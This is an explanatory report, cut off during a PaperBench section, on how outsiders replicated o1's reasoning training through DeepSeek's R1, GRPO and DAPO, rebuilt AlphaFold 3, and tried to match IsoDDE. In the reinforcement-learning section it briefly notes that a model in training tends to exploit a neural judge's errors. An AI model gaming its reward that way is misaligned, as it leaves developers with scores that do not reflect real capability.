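On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The company didn't publish the method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar scores in mathematics and programming, along with its weights and a paper on how to train it. DeepSeek withheld the training code, the data and, at first, many of the settings. In March a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that a plain implementation of DeepSeek's algorithm scored far below DeepSeek's own result, and published the changes that closed the gap.

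Outsiders thus needed about four months when they had only the idea and access, and about two more months once they had a description that omitted some of the settings. Missing code caused little of either delay.

### What the announcement gave away

OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported impressive scores but gave little technical detail. The model ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and would have placed among the top 500 US students on the AIME, a school mathematics competition.

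A rival could still learn a good deal from what OpenAI disclosed about o1. The model reasoned in a chain of thought, meaning ordinary text that it wrote for itself, so the ability didn't require a new kind of network. Large-scale reinforcement learning on that text worked. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes OpenAI's finding that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question. Like the scaling laws behind GPT-3, this finding suggested that other developers could get better results by using more compute. The subjects in which o1 did best also hinted at how OpenAI had trained it, since a computer can easily check a numerical answer or run a program against tests.

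The announcement left out what exactly earned a reward, which questions OpenAI used, and how it kept such a long training run stable. Outsiders proposed several competing theories of how o1 worked, some involving elaborate searches through alternative lines of reasoning. They couldn't settle the matter by reading o1's reasoning, because OpenAI showed users only a summary.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

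The method that DeepSeek published is simpler than many of those theories. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, and give it a question to which the developer knows the answer.
2. Have the model write several solutions. It picks each word partly at random, so the solutions differ.
3. Run a program that compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests.
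4. Adjust the weights so that the text of the successful solutions becomes more likely and the text of the failures less likely. Then repeat with new questions.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the company's existing language model, to produce R1-Zero, without first showing the model worked examples of reasoning. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 solutions per question, or about 5.3 million solutions in total. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked and corrected its own work. Correcting a mistake makes a right final answer more likely, so training reinforces the habit even though no rule rewards it directly.

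The method depends on a reliable check. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model in training tends to exploit the judge's errors. It also left out mathematical proofs, because it is hard to check a proof automatically.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its solutions were unpleasant to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, the company fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

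### Four months to an equivalent

R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2% for o1, and had a competitive programming rating of 2029, against 2061 for o1. OpenAI's model did better on graduate-level science questions, by 75.7% to 71.5%, and was far better at recalling obscure facts. R1 therefore roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it also replicated o1's method.

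The four months are counted from the announcement of o1 and an early version of it. R1 matched a later version of o1, released in December 2024, about a month before R1. OpenAI was therefore four months ahead in showing that the approach worked, but only about a month ahead in its best released product.

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the paper from the ByteDance and Tsinghua team, lists several reasoning models besides DeepSeek's R1 whose developers withheld the training recipe. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and a preview of QwQ-32B from Qwen, Alibaba's model group, appeared before the end of 2024. Kimi k1.5, from another Chinese developer, came out in the same month as R1. Not all of these models matched o1, but at least four developers, including DeepSeek, had released reasoning models within about four months of o1.

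R1's final training was cheap by the standards of large models. Guo and colleagues put it at 147,000 processor hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Meta's copy of GPT-3 required about $6 million of compute. DeepSeek's figure understates R1's full cost because it leaves out training DeepSeek-V3-Base and preparatory experiments on a smaller model. But any developer that already had a strong language model could afford to add reasoning once it knew how.

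### Hint, independent discovery or copying

DeepSeek might have caught up by following OpenAI's hint, by finding the method on its own, or by training on the output of OpenAI's models. These explanations can all be partly true. If the hint was enough, OpenAI lost its lead by announcing the result. If DeepSeek was already working out the method on its own, OpenAI would have gained less by staying silent. If DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs, the leak came through access to the models.

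The dates are consistent with the hint having started the project. Training took roughly 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 for R1, less than two weeks in total, so the final runs fit easily between September and January. Both models are built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was itself new, since its training text extends to July 2024.

But DeepSeek had published the central algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's announcement. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, and used it to improve a small mathematical model. The gain was modest, from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. DeepSeek was therefore already using the algorithm on mathematics, but until OpenAI's announcement it had no public evidence that the same approach on a larger scale would transform a model's abilities. The announcement may have turned an existing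 line of work into a priority at DeepSeek, as GPT-3 did at DeepMind. Rivals may also have had a hint before the announcement, because rumours of an OpenAI reasoning project called Q* had circulated since November 2023.

OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues write that the training text for DeepSeek-V3-Base consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books, and that during the last phase of that training the company didn't deliberately add answers generated by OpenAI's models. They concede that some of the web pages contained many such answers, so the base model may have picked up knowledge from OpenAI's systems indirectly.

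If the July 2024 cutoff is right, those stray answers came from OpenAI's earlier models, not o1, which wasn't released until September. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning, so someone trying to copy the model could collect only its answers and summaries. R1's later training is harder to judge. DeepSeek says it made the reasoning examples with its own models and human editors, but outsiders can't check this because it hasn't released them.

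The best evidence that copying o1 was unnecessary comes from the ByteDance and Tsinghua team. They trained another company's base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on mathematics problems from the web and competition sites, with only the final answers as a guide. The model's AIME score rose from near zero to 50%. Qwen's training data may also have included earlier OpenAI text, but that would have been true of almost any model trained on the web by then, and it hadn't made those models reason like o1.

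On this evidence, the most likely account is that DeepSeek already had most of the method and learned from OpenAI's announcement how much the method could achieve. Copying may have helped with R1's general knowledge or style, but it wasn't needed for the reasoning.

### How GRPO works

GRPO decides how strongly to reinforce each solution by comparing it with the model's other attempts at the same question. Suppose the model writes *n* solutions with rewards *r₁* to *rₙ*. The advantage of solution *i*, which measures how much better it did than the group, is

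*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁, …, rₙ) ÷ standard deviation of r₁, …, rₙ*

If only one of four solutions is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6. Training therefore pushes the model firmly towards the correct solution and gently away from each wrong one. If three of the four are correct, each correct solution has an advantage of about 0.6 and the wrong one has about −1.7, because a rare result always has more influence than a common one.

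Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, computes advantages using a second network that predicts how well each partial solution will turn out. This network is usually about as large as the model itself, so dropping it saves a lot of memory and computation. The prediction is also difficult for long reasoning, because the model may later retract what it wrote at the beginning.

Both algorithms limit how far the model can move in one update. Let *ρ* be the probability that the updated model gives to a token (a word or piece of a word), divided by the probability that the old model gave it. For each token of solution *i*, GRPO tries to maximise

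*the smaller of ρ × Aᵢ and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ*

where "clip" means replacing any value of *ρ* outside the stated range with the nearest end of the range. With the usual *ε* of 0.2, the algorithm gains nothing from making a successful token more than 1.2 times as likely as before, so it stops pushing. GRPO averages this quantity over the tokens of each solution and then over the group. It also subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, called the KL penalty.

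That is nearly the whole algorithm, and a programmer could turn it into code in an afternoon. The hard part is choosing the values and small details around it. For example, PPO has a setting, usually 0.95, that governs how it assigns credit to earlier steps. In DeepSeek's own comparison on the MATH problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at that value but nearly caught up at 1.0. Someone who had reimplemented PPO correctly and kept the default would have concluded that the algorithm was inferior.

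### From 30 points to 50

Yu and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua, had the same kind of problem with GRPO. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47 on the 2024 AIME after training Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning alone. Yu and colleagues trained the same base model with plain GRPO and got 30. They noted that other groups had also struggled to reproduce DeepSeek's results, citing Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project to scale up this kind of training, among others. They suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details.

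They then made five changes, one on top of another:

| Version | AIME 2024 score | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore solutions that hit the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | 2 |
| Penalise excessive length gradually | 41 | 3 |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42 | 1 |
| Drop questions with all-right or all-wrong groups | 50 | 8 |

The 6 points came from correcting a flaw in the rewards. A developer has to set a maximum length for solutions, and a solution that reaches it is cut off before giving an answer. The plain version treats this as a failure, so it punishes the model for reasoning that may have been sound. The team first excluded such solutions from training. Later they put back a milder penalty, which accounts for the 3 points. It starts at 16,384 tokens and increases steadily to a full point at 20,480.

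The team found that the model's solutions to a question quickly became almost identical, which left little to learn from. They traced this to clipping's effect on unlikely tokens. With *ε* at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one update, while one at 90% has no effective limit. The model can therefore easily reinforce its likely choices but can barely increase the probability of unlikely ones. To preserve variety, the team raised the upper clipping limit to 0.28 and kept the lower one at 0.2.

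Plain GRPO also averages within each solution before averaging over the group, so a token in a 10,000-token solution counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token solution. As a result, training did little to discourage long, repetitive nonsense or encourage good long reasoning. Giving every token the same weight added only 1 point, but the team found it made training more stable.

The largest gain came from discarding questions whose sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong. For such a question, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. As the model improves, more questions fall into the all-correct group, and the useful part of each batch shrinks. The team kept sampling until every batch was full of questions with mixed results. This required more solutions but fewer training steps, so it didn't slow training noticeably.

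Yu and colleagues called the complete method DAPO. It beat DeepSeek's score of 47 with half as many training steps. They also removed the KL penalty, arguing that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point, but they did not report a separate score for this change.

The individual gains are less certain than the total. The team averaged 32 runs through the test, but one year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a single point is less than a third of a problem. The gains also depend on the order of the changes. A change that added 8 points at the end might have added more or fewer at the beginning. The 17 points between 30 and 47 may not be due to missing settings alone, because DeepSeek used its own questions, which it didn't release, and the team assembled about 17,000 others. Still, all the versions in the table began with the same model, and the team attributed the whole 20-point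 gain to changes in the training method.

### What the missing settings protected

DeepSeek later published a much longer version of its paper, with many of the values that outsiders had lacked. Guo and colleagues write there that the clipping limit plays "a crucial role" in training. For R1 they set *ε* to 10, fifty times the usual value, so a token with a probability of 1% could rise to 11% in one update before clipping took effect. They credit their colleague Zhibin Gou with proposing the large limit. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team had found the same weakness in the usual limit by experiment and fixed it more cautiously.

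The longer paper also gives settings for the 32-billion-weight model that scored 47, though not its clipping limit. DeepSeek and the outside team both drew 16 solutions per question and made 16 updates from each batch of 8,192 solutions. But DeepSeek used twice the learning rate and allowed solutions of up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 20,480 in the DAPO experiments. Fewer solutions would have been cut off at the higher limit, so DeepSeek may have had little of the problem that accounted for 9 of the outside team's 20 points. DeepSeek also kept the KL penalty, with a small weight, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps so that the penalty didn't hold the model back.

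The outsiders thus found a recipe that worked as well as DeepSeek's without reconstructing the original. Withheld settings are a weaker barrier than they might seem, because an outsider only has to find values that work. One capable team did so about eight weeks after the release of R1.

Nobody needed eight weeks to write the code. The DAPO team built on verl, a free framework for this kind of training, and their first version produced a trained model, but the training was unstable and the model scored only 30. A coding agent that wrote the same program in an hour would have had the same problem, and fixing it required trial runs on a model with 32 billion weights. Yu and colleagues warn that small changes in data or settings can grow into large differences over a long run, and that well-founded expectations about a change often turn out wrong. A university group with a few processors could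 have had the right ideas but been unable to test them.

Withholding the settings stopped only people who wanted to train a reasoning model from scratch, since anyone could download R1 and use it. DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on R1's 800,000 examples, a form of distillation that needs no reinforcement learning.

Withholding the settings stopped protecting any developer once the DAPO team published its code, data and settings. *Reasoning Curriculum* (October 2025) used the DAPO version of GRPO as a matter of course, and *AgentMath* (December 2025) adopted DAPO's higher clipping limit and dropped the KL penalty. Settings like these fit in a few lines, so one open paper, or one employee who changes jobs, can spread them to a whole field.

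However, new choices keep appearing. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a variant that beat plain GRPO by an average of 6.0 points on five mathematics benchmarks (95% interval 1.6 to 10.6) and took almost the same training time. A developer that kept such a variant private would have an advantage of several points until someone else found a comparable improvement.

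### How much private methods matter in general

A single case can't show how much of the difference between developers comes from methods they keep secret. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson of MIT tried to measure this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

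Their regression splits the score into parts:

*log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder*

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, after a correction for guessing. A coefficient of 0.79 means ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. The period effect captures progress shared by all developers. The developer effect captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than their compute and date would predict, and the remainder is specific to each model.

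The researchers also convert each effect into a compute multiplier by dividing it by 0.79 and raising 10 to the power of the result. DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 gives a multiplier of about 2.3, meaning that a typical small developer would have needed about 2.3 times as much compute to get the same result. Microsoft's multiplier is 60.5, and the largest difference between developers is 61-fold.

The best models differ from older ones even more in compute than in these factors. GPT-4.5, the top model at the end of the period, used almost 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, the top model at the start. Shared progress over the same time had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Private methods matter more below the frontier, where they let a company reach a given score with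 a smaller and cheaper model.

The developer effect is a poor measure of secret methods in the narrow sense, because it covers everything that a company's models have in common apart from compute and date. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets, engineering skill and teacher models (the stronger models in distillation) among its sources. Teacher models can distort the figures badly, because the researchers calculate compute as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, which leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A small model that learned from a large one will therefore look extremely efficient even if its developer knows no special technique. An outsider given that developer's code and settings, but not its data or its teacher, might gain very little of the 61-fold advantage.

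The developer effect could also understate what secrecy is worth. It is a single average for each company over the whole period, so a trick that gave one model an advantage for a few months is counted in the unexplained variation, which is large. Among models from the major developers, one at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th, after allowing for developer and date. The estimates are also least precise for the companies with the most to hide. OpenAI's developer effect is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, which is compatible with no private advantage or a very large one, and the compute figures for its models are themselves outside estimates.

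The study mostly excludes reasoning models. The researchers left out ten, including o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. When they included the ten, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor. Developer effects also mattered somewhat more in a separate analysis of difficult mathematics problems than on the general test. Both results fit the history of o1, whose method gave OpenAI a lead in mathematics. That method was public by the spring of 2025, and a regression on later models would count most of its benefit as shared progress.

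## AlphaFold 3, 2024 to 2026: a paper with pseudocode but no code or weights

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shape that biological molecules take when they bind to each other. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, predicts the shapes of proteins, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for it. AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, which include many drugs. A drug often works by fitting into a pocket on a protein, so a chemist who can predict the fit has fewer candidates to make and test.

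DeepMind developed AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. They described the model in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 and included pseudocode, but they withheld the code and weights and let outsiders use the model only through a website. Most of the raw training data was public, so an outsider with enough computing power seemed to lack little except the code. This makes AlphaFold 3 a better test than GPT-3 of what withholding code protects.

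### What the paper contained

Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, describe a program that works roughly like this:

1. The user enters the sequence of each protein, DNA or RNA chain, and a line of text that encodes the structure of each small molecule.
2. The program finds related protein sequences from other organisms and lines them up. Positions that changed together during evolution are probably close together in the folded protein.
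3. A large network builds a table with an entry for every pair of units in the complex and refines it in 48 successive blocks. A unit is one link of a chain or one atom of a small molecule.
4. A second network starts with random positions for all the atoms and removes the randomness step by step, using the table as a guide. This technique is called diffusion.
5. The program normally produces 25 structures in this way, estimates the accuracy of each, and returns the best.

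The paper's supplement gives tables of settings and pseudocode for the algorithms. The experimental structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of about 200,000 structures, and DeepMind used none released after 30 September 2021.

Part of the training data was missing. DeepMind had added tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's most confident predictions, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, and many more of the sequence alignments from step 2. Outsiders could generate both from public sources, but only with a lot of computing.

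### The protest and *Nature*'s defence

The website initially allowed ten predictions a day, for non-commercial use only, and accepted only certain small molecules. Users therefore couldn't try the model on a new drug candidate, although one of the paper's central claims was that the model could predict how such molecules bind.

On 14 May a group of scientists sent *Nature* a letter of protest, which more than 1,000 people eventually signed. One of the writers, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) quotes the letter's prediction that the pseudocode would "require months of effort to turn into workable code that approximates the performance". The writers also doubted that anyone could fully check a reimplementation against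 AlphaFold 3, because access to it was so restricted.

Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor in chief, replied that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code and considers biosecurity and ethical problems when it decides. In such cases it asks for an alternative that supports reproducibility, such as pseudocode.

DeepMind gave a commercial reason. Its head of AI for science, Pushmeet Kohli, told *Nature* that the company had to balance scientists' access against Alphabet's wish to pursue drug discovery through Isomorphic. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion essay from ASBMB, points out that DeepMind never explicitly cited biosecurity. The commercial reason also fits the facts better. If the model was dangerous, it made little sense to publish detailed pseudocode, which helped the well-equipped groups that could do most with the model. A block on new small molecules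 could serve either a commercial or a biosecurity purpose.

DeepMind soon doubled the daily limit to 20 and promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It published the code on 11 November 2024, almost exactly six months after the paper. The licence ruled out commercial use, and scientists had to apply for the weights. Goddard (2024) told colleagues in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that approval took two or three days. Academics who got the weights could not fine-tune the model or distil it into another one.

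### The race to rebuild it

By then outsiders had their own versions.

| Date | Release | Team | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AlphaFold 3 website | DeepMind and Isomorphic | Non-commercial, with a daily limit |
| August 2024 | HelixFold3 | Baidu | Non-commercial |
| September 2024 | Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | Code non-commercial at first |
| November 2024 | AlphaFold 3 code | DeepMind | Non-commercial, weights on application |
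| November 2024 | Boltz-1 | MIT | Any use |
| January 2025 | Protenix report | ByteDance | Any use |
| October 2025 | OpenFold3-preview | OpenFold, an academic project | Any use |

Less than four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper, Baidu claimed comparable accuracy for its own model. About ten days later, Chai Discovery, an American start-up, reported a score for its model, Chai-1, on PoseBusters, one of the tests in DeepMind's paper. PoseBusters has 428 structures, each of a protein with a small molecule attached. A prediction succeeds if the molecule's atoms are on average within 2 ångströms (about the width of two atoms) of their true positions. Chai-1 succeeded in 77% of cases and AlphaFold 3 in 76%, a difference of about four structures, so the two models were level on this test.

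Drug companies could use the Boltz-1 model without restriction. *Boltz-1* describes it as the first fully commercially accessible open-source model to reach AlphaFold 3's reported accuracy. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues released the model's weights, its data, and the code for training and running it, which was more than DeepMind released that month.

The first usable equivalent thus took about four months, and the first unrestricted one about six. Matching everything AlphaFold 3 does took much longer. In February 2026, *Nature*'s news team still said the models built on its design had "come close" to fully matching it.

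Antibodies were the main weakness. The immune system uses these proteins to recognise its targets, and many modern drugs are antibodies. Isomorphic Labs (2026) tested its newest system on 334 difficult cases. The system predicted the contact between antibody and target very accurately 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, the MIT team's model of June 2025. These ratios suggest that AlphaFold 3 succeeded eight to nine times as often as Boltz-2, which came out 13 months later.

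That ratio probably overstates the gap. Isomorphic stood to benefit from the result, and a strict threshold turns moderate differences in quality into large ratios. Antibody scores also depend on how many times the user runs the model. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's accuracy on antibodies was still rising after 1,000 runs with different random starting points. But even if the true ratio was three or four, the best-known open model was well behind on a commercially valuable task.

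The gap with AlphaFold 3 closed in 2026. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (Hua, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares several models on antibodies and places ByteDance's Protenix-v2 above AlphaFold 3. Protenix-v2 dates from April 2026, 23 months after DeepMind's paper. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing model, but they had no obvious reason to favor ByteDance.

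### What took the time

None of the teams has published a breakdown of its hours, but several have described what they found difficult. The MIT team built Boltz-1 in four months, so it started in about July 2024 and finished around when DeepMind released its code. The protest letter's forecast of "months of effort" was about right for the project as a whole.

Corso, one of Boltz-1's three lead developers, said the biggest challenge was the scale of the data, training and computing, which exceeded anything the laboratory had done. Ouyang reports in *Democratizing science with Boltz-1* that most academic experiments in the field use only a handful of graphics processors at once. The team got computing time from the US Department of Energy and from a company, Genesis Therapeutics, which also helped with engineering. Wohlwend added that the Protein Data Bank is better suited to biologists than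 to model training, and that the team needed a lot of trial and error to understand the many odd cases in the data.

Wohlwend and colleagues used about a quarter of DeepMind's computing time to train their model. They ran 68,000 steps of 128 examples each, about 8.7 million examples in total, while DeepMind ran nearly 150,000 steps of 256, about 38 million. Wohlwend's team credits part of the reduction to its own improvements. The team also drew about half its early training examples from some 270,000 predicted structures that OpenFold had already published while copying AlphaFold 2, so it didn't have to generate a collection as large as DeepMind's.

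The pseudocode itself had problems. The MIT team began by reproducing the published design and then changed several details, and it notes that some of the differences may simply correct reporting mistakes in DeepMind's paper. One concerns how much each training example counts. During training the developer adds a random amount of noise, *t*, to the atoms' true positions, and the network learns to remove it. With *σ* standing for a constant that reflects the typical spread of the atoms, the two versions are:

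*published: (t² + σ²) ÷ (t + σ)²*

*Boltz-1: (t² + σ²) ÷ (t × σ)²*

The only difference is that the published formula has a plus sign where Boltz-1's has a multiplication sign. In the published version, a training example with little noise (*t* = 0.1*σ*) counts 1.7 times as much as a noisier one (*t* = *σ*), while in Boltz-1's version it counts about 50 times as much. Examples with little noise teach the network fine local detail, such as the angles between bonds, so a program that followed the published formula would run normally but put far less emphasis on that detail.

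The MIT team also changed the layers of the diffusion network. In the pseudocode, each layer applies two operations to its input, adds the results and passes on only the sum. The team instead applied the operations one after the other and added each operation's result to its input, as most networks of this type do. This preserves the original input and lets the second operation build on the first. The team also reordered the steps that process the sequence alignments, and found that Ligo Biosciences, which was working on its own open version, had independently noticed something similar.

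An experienced developer would probably have recognised both as departures from standard practice. A coding agent told to follow the pseudocode exactly might have copied them. It is hard to say how much copying them would have reduced accuracy, because the MIT team tested its changes only on smaller models and did not measure them separately at full size. The team did find that one of its more elaborate additions, which realigns the atoms after every diffusion step, made little difference to the finished model.

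OpenFold had much more trouble with data. Its leader, Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, wanted to rebuild the training collection as well as the model, and estimates that the data cost around $15 million to make. The project's business manager estimates that it used about $17 million of donated computing in total. If the two estimates are comparable, nearly nine-tenths of the computing went into making the data. That would explain much of the 17 months before the first preview, and faster programming would have saved very little time.

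Tuning was harder than it had been for AlphaFold 2, which OpenFold largely reproduced in its first training run. AlQuraishi told Understanding AI that the different kinds of molecule "are often in contention", so a change that improves predictions for one kind can worsen them for another. This may be why the early versions matched AlphaFold 3 on small molecules but not on antibodies.

### What DeepMind gained

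Withholding the code and weights gave Isomorphic about four months as the only company able to run a model of this quality freely on new drug candidates, and about two years in which it probably had the best one for antibodies. The code accounts for a small part of this advantage, since DeepMind's program was public for non-commercial use from November 2024 and open models still trailed on antibodies more than a year later. Their developers did not have DeepMind's weights, which came from a large data collection, a long training run and a good balance between competing tasks.

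The restrictions also had a downside for the company. Drug companies didn't want to depend on Google, and OpenFold's 37 members now share its costs in return for early access to its models and a vote on its priorities. OpenFold publishes its models and training data for everyone, so each new team starts with more than the last one had.

### Isomorphic's undisclosed successor

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic announced the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), the system it had compared with AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. This time it withheld the description too. Its 27-page technical report gives results but few details of how to achieve them, and outsiders cannot use the system, even through a website.

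The company says IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest part of Runs N' Poses, a test of small molecules and pockets unlike those in the training data. It also says IsoDDE predicts binding strength more accurately than slow physics-based simulations and finds pockets on a protein from the sequence alone. In one example, IsoDDE located a hidden pocket on the protein cereblon that experimenters had only recently reported. Nobody outside the company and its partners can check these results on proteins of their own choosing.

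*‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Scientific American's reprint of the *Nature* news report, quotes AlQuraishi calling IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" and adding that "we know nothing of the details". He thought its success with unfamiliar molecules meant the company had done something new. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, called the models "profoundly different" from other efforts and said the company had no plans to reveal how they work. He hoped the report would "galvanize" other teams.

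One team claimed to have caught up within five months. In July 2026 Hua and colleagues at Aureka AI Research released OpenDDE, with its code and weights, and reported "IsoDDE-level" accuracy. They modified the AlphaFold 3 design rather than rediscovering Isomorphic's method. They tripled the width of the central network, added a stage that processes parts of each molecular unit, and trained the model for about 414,000 processor hours. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1, that would cost around $830,000. Some of the training data came from OpenFold's release, so Aureka got for free part of what had cost OpenFold millions.

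In a set of newly published structures, OpenDDE predicted 66.4% of the antibody contacts at least acceptably, compared with 50.0% for the first version of Protenix and 25.0% for Boltz-1. But the claim that it equals IsoDDE is weakly supported, because Hua and colleagues could compare their model only with Isomorphic's published figures, and their own graph of accuracy against training scale still shows a gap between the two. *Calpha* (2026), which compares another model with OpenDDE, confirms that the OpenDDE software passes its built-in test but doesn't check its accuracy against any outside figure.

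OpenDDE also leaves out most of what made IsoDDE remarkable. Its developers don't claim that it can predict where small molecules bind or rank how strongly they do, and they found that performance on one kind of contact was a poor guide to performance on the other. For drug-like molecules, IsoDDE still seemed to have no public equal in October 2026.

Private data may be the reason. Drug companies hold hundreds of thousands of unpublished protein structures, possibly more than the whole Protein Data Bank. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals noted that Isomorphic had tried extensively to get access to such data before its report, so outsiders can't tell how much the data contributed. Isomorphic says its strategy combines public data, synthetic data and sources it tries to license. Jaderberg said that the versions Isomorphic builds with partners use different data from the version in the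 report, which suggests that the partners' structures did not produce the published results.

Corso, who now leads Boltz as a separate organisation, doubts that private data was essential, because his team was still finding large improvements with public data. OpenDDE's results support his view for antibodies, since Aureka used only public sources. They provide no evidence about small molecules, where the companies' unpublished collections would matter most.

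## Rebuilding published papers without their code: the experiments

The MIT team that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 from its paper were specialists, and they needed four months. In 2026 several groups tested how often AI agents can do similar work on papers from across machine learning. The agents could usually turn a paper into a program, but far fewer of those programs reproduced the paper's result. They did about twice as well when they had the original code.

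### Sharing an idea instead of code

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, published a description of a program without the program. *LLM Wiki* (Karpathy, 2026) explains how to have a language model keep a personal encyclopedia. The user puts articles and papers in a folder, and the model summarises each one, updates the related pages and notes any contradictions. Karpathy called the document an "idea file" and told readers to paste it into their own coding agent, which would work out the details with them. In his announcement, which Agentpedia quotes, he wrote that in the era of such agents "there is less of a point/need of sharing the specific code/app". Lobsterpack went further in a blog post, *Karpathy's LLM Wiki and the rise of 'idea files'*, and wrote that the unit of sharing was "shifting from code to intent".

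Karpathy's reasoning about sharing also applies to secrecy. If an agent can write a program from its description for a few dollars, a developer who publishes the description also gives away the program, and keeping the code private delays a competitor by only an afternoon. The argument gets stronger as agents improve, because a better agent can work from a vaguer description. The strongest form of the argument is that code is no longer a separate layer, because anyone who has the description effectively has the code.

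Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) point out that scientists communicate through publications rather than code, and ask whether reproducing a social science result requires the analysis code.

Karpathy's own example worked well for the journalist Casey Newton, who had Anthropic's Claude build him a wiki of this kind and describes the result with enthusiasm in *An LLM wiki changed how I work*. Other people posted their versions under Karpathy's file. One runs a wiki of about 7,500 notes on a network of servers. Karpathy had suggested that a plain index page would be enough for about 100 sources, so for a wiki this large the user had to add a database, two kinds of search and several safeguards against outdated entries. Another commenter worried that a model that keeps rewriting its pages would gradually lose detail or turn its own errors into accepted facts. The idea file was enough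 to get these people started, but they had to work out many of the details by running the system.

A wiki is also an easy test, because it has no correct result and works if its owner likes it. Someone rebuilding a research result needs a program that reaches a particular level of performance. The claim that code hardly matters therefore depends both on whether an agent can write working code from a description and on whether that code reaches the reported performance.

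### Replication before coding agents

Before AI agents existed, people could often reproduce papers without the authors' code. In 2019 Edward Raff reported trying to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers this way and succeeding with 162, or 64% (cited in *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

Gundersen and colleagues had a much lower success rate than Raff in their 2024 study, which allowed at most 40 hours per paper. They reproduced 86% of the studies that came with code and data, but only 33% of those that came with data alone. The data-only group was small, at about 15 studies if ten failures left a 33% success rate. The time limit may explain part of the difference from Raff's result.

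Both studies suggest that withholding code seldom stopped a skilled person from rebuilding a paper if they were willing to spend long enough on it, but it made the work slower and less certain. Coding agents might have removed most of that disadvantage, and the first large test of this came in 2025.

### PaperBench

In OpenAI's PaperBench, published by Starace and colleagues in 2025, an agent tries to replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) without the authors' code. Graders use checklists that the benchmark's developers wrote with the original authors. Each checklist breaks a replication into many small requirements. Some concern whether the agent wrote a piece of code, others whether the code ran, and others whether the results matched.

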